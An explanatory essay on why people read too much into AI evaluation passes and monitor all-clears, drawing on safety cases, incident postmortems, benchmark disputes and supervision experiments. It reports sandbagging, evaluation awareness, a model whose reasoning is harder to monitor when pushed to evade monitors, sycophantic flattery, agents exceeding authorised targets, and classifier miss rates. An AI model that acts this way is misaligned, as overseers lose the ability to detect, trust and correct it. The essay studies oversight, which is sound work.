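Evaluations cover only the hazards someone chose to test for. Google DeepMind checks its Gemini models for dangerous abilities in three categories: misuse by people, AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these categories leave gaps, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned.

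A result also depends on the setting. A bad answer in a chat window may do no damage, but the same model could delete files if it controlled a computer. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites research in which attackers got around a model's safeguards by splitting a harmful request across several harmless-looking messages. A test that uses one message at a time can't detect that weakness.

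A pass may not hold for the next version of a model. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind sets an early-warning threshold for each dangerous ability. If a model stays below it, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't have that ability. The pass is therefore meant to cover models that don't exist yet. This is reasonable if the threshold leaves enough room for progress between tests, but progress can be faster than expected. Developers are also trying to improve some of these abilities because they make a model more useful.

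Evaluation awareness can make a pass misleading even when the test covers the hazard, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use or hide an ability it has (sandbagging). If the model behaves as usual, recognising the test does no harm.

Test scenarios can be easy to tell from real work. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) contrasts two ways for a model to learn that its company will soon replace it. In the first, the model is told about the replacement in a few sentences, told that it could secretly copy itself, and asked whether it will do so. In the second, the news is in an email about a software update, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, and nobody mentions copying. A model could reasonably guess that the first is a test.

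The earlier example with full coverage can show how much evaluation awareness could matter. In that example, 5% of systems have a hazard and the check catches 90% of those. If half of the hazardous systems recognised the test and behaved like sound ones during it, the check would flag only 47.5% of hazardous systems, and the chance of a hazard after a pass would rise from 0.55% to about 2.8%. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a system that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

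Evaluators can look for signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but that may be getting harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. These tests didn't measure evaluation awareness, but if a model can leave some of its reasoning unwritten, its failure to mention a test is weaker evidence that it didn't notice one.

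### Updates that passed, then failed in use

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

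OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good, especially those on behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. However, some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

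The user trial was probably misleading about sycophancy. Many people like agreement, so a sycophantic model may well do better in such a trial than an honest one. If so, a good result should have slightly raised OpenAI's estimate of how likely the model was to be sycophantic. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its user trials measure the same kind of rating, so the trial partly tested whether the model had learned what it was trained to do.

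Testing the changes separately didn't reveal the problem either. OpenAI tests many of the changes in an update individually before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. The company thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It also evaluated the combined model, but didn't test it for sycophancy.

This looks like automation bias because OpenAI discounted a warning that contradicted its measurements, although some of those measurements were people's ratings rather than automated results. The decision may still have been reasonable at the time, since the testers' warning was vague and some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they have such doubts about most updates, ignoring one more was a small risk, but if they rarely do,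 the company should have delayed the launch.

Anthropic described a similar decision a year later. On 16 April 2026, it added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep the model's answers short. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality in the evaluations the company ran, so "we felt confident about the change". While investigating complaints from users, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

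Anthropic's staff clearly treated passing one set of tests as a reason for confidence about coding in general. It is harder to judge whether they were too confident, because they had tested the change for weeks and a 3% drop on one evaluation is small. A team that runs more evaluations is also more likely to find a drop by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in both versions.

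Another fault in Claude Code got past many more checks. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. People and automated tools had reviewed the code, it had passed several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff had been using the product. But the bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions where staff might have noticed it. Passing many checks adds little assurance if none of them could have reproduced the conditions in which the fault occurs.

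The bug could be found by reading the code. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, found it when Anthropic later provided the change and the other code needed to understand it, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Users had been complaining since early March, and Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Staff may have taken the complaints less seriously because the evaluations looked normal, which would be another case of reading too much into a pass, but neither account establishes that they did.

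### Faults too small for the test to notice

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes earlier faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. The systems that deliver its answers had changed, but the model had not. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a bug in the software that helps choose each next word, sometimes discarded the most likely one.

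Anthropic says that its evaluations didn't capture the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". The first fault shows why noise matters. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so it could have lowered that model's score by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a test of 500 questions that the model usually gets 80% right, the score varies by about 1.8 points through chance alone. An unchanged score on such a test would therefore be almost no evidence against a fault of this size. (The size of the test is only an illustration.)

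The fault did more harm than the average suggests. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people received many poor answers in a row. It also affected more requests after a routine change on 29 August, reaching 16% of requests to that model in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

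Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive, which should raise the detection rate, and by planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Running them there would also test the systems around the model, since a good score on a research computer is little evidence of how the model will behave on a server that handles requests differently.

All of these accounts come from companies explaining something their customers had already noticed, so they have the same limitation as accident reports. Companies rarely write about updates that they released on similar evidence and that worked well. A company may also find it easier to admit that its tests had a gap than that it rushed. However, unlike the pilots in the Detroit crash, the people who made these decisions could describe their reasons.

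### One model with two scores

In September 2026, many more people drew conclusions from a single result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by the non-profit foundation ARC Prize. It places an AI agent in a series of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal itself. Humans can solve all the games, and the score depends partly on how many moves the agent needs compared with people.

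ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long sessions. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

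| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory evidently mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Both scores are correct, but the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies, and the higher one is a better guide to what Astra can do in these games when a developer uses the features made for it. A reader who sees only one score can't tell which purpose it suits.

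OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". In a table, it listed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it explained in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage printed 99.9% and 7.8% together without explaining that the harnesses differed.

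OpenAI had good reason to know how much the harness mattered. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how much GPT-5.6 Sol improved with much the same features. If the 7.8% had also tripled, Sol's score would have been about 23%. Astra was therefore a large improvement whichever harness is used for both models, though the mismatched comparison exaggerated it.

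### From a puzzle score to general intelligence

The larger claim was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on launch day with the words in its title. In the more cautious version given in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model".

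ARC Prize drew a different conclusion from the same result. It called Astra a noticeable step forward but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize had said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

The case shows more clearly that journalists misread a comparison than that Brockman read too much into a test. TNW says that OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% puzzle score. But Brockman's reported remarks don't mention the benchmark, and OpenAI published many other results that day, including ones on office work, programming and mathematics. Business Standard also notes that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

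The same announcement contained evidence against inferring a similar leap in general ability from the score. In the version OpenAI cited of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from a range of tests, Astra scored 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks, so these figures don't settle which model is better. They do show that a model can improve enormously on one benchmark while barely improving on a broader measure.

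The announcement also contained a safety result that readers could easily take to show more than was tested. OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment. One piece of evidence it gave was a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra in none.

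That is good evidence of improvement on this kind of task, and OpenAI claimed only "greater" confidence. But by the rule of three, a rate of zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, and the test covers only one way an agent might exceed its instructions. On another of OpenAI's tests, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22% for its predecessor. The result also doesn't cover later versions. By the time Live Science examined the AGI claim, OpenAI had abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

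Readers sometimes can't find out enough to interpret a result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whose criticisms TNW summarises, looked up OpenAI's internal test of how often Astra makes things up. Astra's system card didn't say how many items the test had, so readers can't work out how much the score might have varied by chance. The published rate also changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version, the harness and the run.

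### A name for the problem, but no measurement

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test but people interpret as evidence of broader safety. This is nearly the same as taking a pass to cover more than was tested. The term is easy to misunderstand, because it applies even when nobody intends to deceive and the model behaves no differently in the test.

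They argue that benchmarks use limited tasks and simplified settings, while the most important failures often develop over long interactions or involve several systems and people. A benchmark score can therefore become the main justification for using a system even though the benchmark doesn't test for those failures. The argument is plausible, and the GPT-4o update fits it well. But their paper is a perspective piece that draws on other people's studies and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

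One proposal is that organisations watch for a gap between a system's benchmark results and its rate of incidents in use. A large gap would show that the benchmark was a poor guide, but not that anyone had trusted it too much. A cautious manager might know the benchmark was weak and release the system anyway because it was useful and the likely harm was small. To tell whether managers had read too much into the score, an organisation would also have to record what they concluded from it before the incidents occurred.

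### A safety case that claimed more than its tests

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that developers supplement benchmark scores with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the safety case from outside the company in 2026, with six people each working about one day a week for three months.

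DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and how people are using it. DeepMind concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities because the model did poorly on tests designed to measure them, where a low score counts as a pass.

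The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to narrow claims, such as that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. They gave only weak support to the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacks these abilities in actual use. Some of the tests overlapped, so they provided less separate evidence than their number suggested. The case didn't specify whether the system in question included tools, long-term memory or other additions, which might make a model more capable than it was in the tests. DeepMind also hadn't proved that the model wasn't sandbagging. (A proof is a lot to ask, but even good evidence on this point would have helped.)

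These gradings are judgments rather than measurements. The reviewers gave no numbers because the probabilities they would have needed were too subjective. They also began by trying to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract a developer's tendency to look for confirmation. This may have made them harsher than a neutral reader.

Their objection to the first step is partly convincing. DeepMind assumed that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues give two counterexamples in which a single faulty software update caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2012, an update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows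 computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone.

However, the Knight Capital losses were below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate sabotage, which overseers might be more likely to notice. CrowdStrike is still a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. It suggests that a model making such a change on purpose would have to escape notice only once, though it doesn't show how much stealth that would take.

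It is also unclear whether anyone at DeepMind relied on the safety case. Barrett and colleagues, who had limited contact with the company, couldn't tell whether it had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. They assessed it by the standards appropriate for a release decision. If it was only research, its broad claim may never have made anyone less careful. The review therefore shows that DeepMind's claim went further than its tests supported, but not that the claim misled an overseer.

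The reviewers could identify the step that needed more evidence because DeepMind had written out its argument, which gave them much more to examine than a list of benchmark scores would have. They praised the company for being unusually explicit and for publishing its tests.

### Asking a model what it would do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise questionnaire-like tests, which briefly describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, often with a list of possible answers. In one example, the model is asked to imagine it is a babysitter and to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Test-makers then combine the answers into a measure of a broad quality such as safety or trustworthiness.

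Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that such answers predict what the same model would do as an agent, because the two situations differ so much. An agent has to pick out the relevant facts from a large amount of material, as in their example of the email about a software update. It can take many different actions instead of choosing from a list, and those actions change what it sees next. The software around the model also affects how it reasons and plans. If behaviour depends on any of these differences, a good answer may be poor evidence of how the agent will behave.

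Questionnaires may still be useful despite these differences. Personality questionnaires for people are also very unlike daily life, and psychologists judge them by whether the answers correlate with behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the same standard applies to AI. They call their arguments and evidence preliminary and say the question is still open.

Even a weak questionnaire might be useful, because any model that fails it would be worth investigating, though a pass would offer almost no reassurance. Suppose 99% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones choose the right answer about the babysitter. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by five, while a right answer divides them by only about 1.04.

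Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also expect readers to read too much into the results of these tests, even when the test-makers don't, because many of the tests have names that refer to safety, ethics or trust. They give no data on readers, but they show that some test-makers make very broad claims themselves. The paper that introduced one popular test, TrustLLM, describes itself as a comprehensive study of trustworthiness. It mentions that models may raise new concerns when they use tools, but gives no general warning that its results might not apply to agents.

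### Evaluators who limit their own claims

Many evaluators are careful about what they say their results show. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, with a table of every effort level it had tested. It plans to report both kinds of result in future. METR also interpreted its study of AI patches cautiously. DeepMind listed important objections to its own safety case, although Barrett and colleagues complain that it didn't explain why the remaining risks were acceptable.

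Some reporting has also been careful. Business Standard said that Astra's 99.9% needs a caveat whenever someone quotes it, and explained the difference between the two harnesses.

These examples suggest that not everyone involved in AI evaluation reads too much into a pass, but they don't show how often people do. None of the records compares groups, such as officials who were told what the tests covered and officials who saw the same scores without that explanation. An evaluator's caution also shows only what the evaluator understood, and readers may take away something different.

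People can drop a claim's stated limit the first time they repeat it. In a quote for OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The last three words limit the claim to a set of puzzle games. Without them, it becomes a claim about human ability in general. TNW has acknowledged that its follow-up article on AGI described human parity without explaining that the result came from OpenAI's preferred harness. ARC Prize had published that information on launch day.

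## Do people supervising AI agents accept a monitor's all-clear too readily?

An AI agent can run commands, edit files and send messages much faster than a person can follow. Its supervisor may approve each action, check a sample, or look only at what an AI monitor flags. No published experiment seems to have compared supervisors who see a "safe" verdict on an agent's actions with supervisors who see no verdict. In the nearest experiments, people often approve harmful actions or miss faults in an agent's work, but most of these experiments can't show whether a "safe" verdict was the reason.

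### What a quiet monitor covers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a well-documented example. It normally asks users for permission before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, an AI model called a classifier makes most of those decisions, and the user hears about a blocked action only if Claude asks for approval or keeps getting blocked.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier looks for actions that would destroy something, leak data, weaken security or go beyond what the user asked for. It isn't consulted when the agent reads files, or when the agent edits files inside the user's project. A session with no blocked actions is therefore no evidence that the code works, and a user who takes it as a sign of good code is assuming the classifier checked more than it did.

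Anthropic has published several miss rates for hazards the classifier does cover. The later figures come from its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real actions that went beyond what employees had authorised (March 2026) | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside (March 2026) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human testers (August 2026) | 1,053 | 11% |
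| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements (August 2026) | Not given | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is probably the best guide to ordinary use, but it comes from only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or that came to light later, so if the classifier and the employees tend to overlook the same things, the true miss rate is higher.

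The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. By the earlier formula, a pass from the first stage alone would divide the odds that an action is dangerous by about 14, while a pass from the whole system divides them by about 6. The second stage means users are interrupted far less often, but each pass gives them less assurance.

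Suppose the classifier examines 10,000 actions by an agent, and 20 are dangerous. It will flag about 17 of those and 40 harmless ones. Any one unflagged action has only about a 0.03% chance of being dangerous, so it makes sense for a supervisor to trust it. But if the misses are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one dangerous action went unflagged, so the supervisor would probably be wrong to conclude that the whole run was safe.

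Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would help. By the rule of three, a supervisor who examines 300 and finds none that are dangerous can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all unflagged actions are. This assumes the supervisor would recognise a dangerous action. Even then, 10,000 unflagged actions could include as many as about 100 dangerous ones.

### When the same silence means less

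Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. That became harder with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down information that would reveal misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes the card as explaining that OpenAI tested the model both with and without pushing it to evade its monitors.

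An unflagged chain of reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour from Astra than from Sol, even though it looks the same to a supervisor. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour. The number of flags alone can't show which, but OpenAI's separate alignment tests favour the first explanation.

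The earlier check with full coverage shows how the two changes could combine. It caught 90% of hazards, and a pass left a 0.55% chance of one. If it caught only 60%, a pass would leave a 2.2% chance. Even if the new model were half as likely to have a hazard to begin with, the chance after a pass would be about 1.1%, twice what it was before. (These numbers are illustrative. OpenAI's results don't translate directly into a detection rate for its monitors, which also look at what the model does.)

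A supervisor who learned how much to trust silence from Sol would have to relearn it for Astra. Claude Code's classifier should be less exposed to this problem because it ignores the agent's reasoning and judges the agent's actions against the user's requests. But it would miss a bad intention that showed in the agent's reasoning if the actions looked harmless.

### What approval rates can't show

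In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were approving by reflex.

Users may have been approving requests too readily, but their approval rate doesn't show it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.9%. Someone who approves 97% refuses 30 in every 1,000, which may or may not include the dangerous one. To tell a careful user from a careless one, Anthropic would need to know which requests each refused.

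Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan because they want a different feature, which is rarely a reason to reject a routine command. The gap between 3% and 39% is therefore weak evidence that users pay too little attention to commands.

A permission request also isn't a pass, because no check has cleared the action. Users who approve it unread are monitoring too little, but they read too much into the request only if they assume that Claude wouldn't ask to do anything dangerous. Many users have turned off some or all of these requests. About half of active command-line users have set up a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

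Others may read the request without being able to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. User review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a short command to run a script can look routine whatever the script contains.

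Trends in approval are just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved more pull requests from AI agents over time. Among reviewers who had dealt with at least two agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of three agents. This counts against improvement in a single agent as the explanation, but all three may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which tasks to give them. The paper says its comparison between agents has too little data for a controlled test.

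Experience seems to change how people supervise as well as how much. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and survey responses from software practitioners, found that how closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels and their trust in the agent, but also on time and fatigue.

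### Dangerous requests among routine ones

When researchers plant a dangerous request, they know that people should refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and the testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. When given the same commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

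Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like the effect of habit or fatigue, though testers who had long sessions may also have differed from the rest.

The published counts also show that adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers had refused only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The testers were working without auto mode, so they can't have been deferring to it. The commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

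The 13.6% probably understates how well people protect their own work, because a bad command in the test environment could damage nothing the testers cared about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar problem in research on AI advice. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not, and all four had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was explaining why auto mode would become the default. Still, better motivation would have to make an enormous difference to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%. In March, the company had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

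No monitor had cleared these commands, so the study can't show how people respond to an all-clear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing this by comparing people who had a monitor with people who didn't. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

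One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. For another group of 44, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The first group blocked 59.6% of those seven, and the second blocked 53.9%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. But the result suggests that people didn't become much more suspicious of an action when a monitor referred it to them.

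That finding concerns only flagged actions. The model had flagged every harmful action, so the study couldn't test whether participants would miss one that went unflagged. Some of the approvals also weren't clearly mistakes. More than 80% of people in each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many users might welcome.

A third group of 35 wrote their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They mostly told the assistant to ask first, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Yan estimates that their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on each action individually. The study doesn't establish why they approved so much. They may have felt that their own rules already protected them, but they reported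 feeling no more in control than the other groups.

### Faulty code behind a passing check

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether people read too much into a pass looked at an agent's finished work rather than its individual actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made it fail the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks.

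The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent. Even so, they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

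People were nearly as confident when they missed a fault as when they fixed one, so their confidence would have been a poor warning sign. Time was a better one, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the faults they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. However, finding a fault creates more work, so the extra time may partly be a result of success. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but more frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

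Seeing a check fail may have helped participants briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and across all the tasks, seeing a failure first made no difference. Participants did better in the second half of the study, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out.

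Every hidden fault came with a passing check, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses the pass caused. Some faults were simply hard, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A fourth group of tasks, with the same hidden faults but no check on screen, would have separated the effect of the pass from the difficulty of the faults. The study does show that most people who were told about a check's limits were still confident in faulty code that had passed it.

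### Judging a model that is usually right

A supervisor may also have to decide whether to believe an AI's answer on a subject they know little about. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people check models more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple forms of help. In both cases, participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

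In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial answer, discussed it with a version of GPT-3.5, then answered again. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

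People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have reached 75% by always accepting its answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the overall difference wasn't significant. Reading both arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. The chance of a bonus made no difference.

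The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They first read GPT-4's answer to a question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The freelancers with the list scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing an AI answer, scored 73%.

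Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they confirmed any part of it. A supervisor who verifies three true statements in an agent's report could easily become more confident in a fourth that is false.

Ten people in the study never saw the AI's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who did see the answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have moved people's scores towards the AI's own, helping weak judges and holding back strong ones, but an unaided group of ten is too small to establish this.

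In the first study, Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Scores on tests of numeracy and logic were only weakly related to success. Catching contradictions may not work on a model that is consistently wrong.

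These results concern an AI's claims about the world, not a monitor's report that it found nothing. Most participants were also sensible to defer to the model, which was right far more often than they were. The error was becoming more confident after research that should have exposed a wrong answer.

### The link borrowed from aviation and medicine

Developers have measured how often some monitors miss dangerous actions. Researchers have measured how often people approve planted dangerous actions, and how confident people are after missing a fault that passed a check. Nobody seems to have measured whether supervisors open fewer logs, or judge unflagged actions more leniently, when a monitor raises no alert than they would without the monitor.

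The evidence for that link comes from other settings, mainly students in simulated cockpits, medical students using prescribing software and radiologists reading X-rays. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) relies on the "irony of automation", an older idea that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. Liu and Gao's experiments on false assurances used AI reviewers, so they don't provide evidence about people supervising AI agents either.

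The inference is reasonable, but the size of the effect may not carry over. The radiologists missed almost none of the mislabelled cancers when they worked alone, so a false "Normal" could lower their detection rate a lot. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands without a monitor. If real users are similar, a false all-clear could lower their detection rate by at most about 14 percentage points. The rate could fall furthest among supervisors who now check carefully, and nobody has yet tested them with a monitor that sometimes misses dangerous commands.

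## What makes people read a pass more accurately?

Researchers have tested several ways to stop people relying too heavily on automated aids, almost always with hazards the aid was supposed to detect. A remedy that works for those hazards may not help someone who thinks the aid covers more than it does. It may also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

### Warnings about how the aid fails

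A warning is the easiest remedy. Three experiments at the University of Warwick tested warnings about software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. In each, 40 people without medical training learned what a cancer looked like and then searched hundreds of images. A red box correctly framed 60% of the cancers. For another 20%, the box was in the wrong place, and for the remaining 20%, the image had no box. Half the participants read about the benefits of the boxes and half about their drawbacks.

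In the first experiment, people read a one-sentence warning that using the boxes incorrectly was likely to make them miss a cancer. It made no difference. In the second, the researchers told one group that the boxes were often wrong and to ignore them, and told the other group to use them. The warned group missed fewer of the cancers outside a misplaced box and raised fewer false alarms about boxes on healthy tissue. Both differences were statistically significant, but the evidence was weak, because the results were only about twice as likely if the warning worked as if it didn't. In the third experiment, only 10% of the images had a cancer, and the same warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

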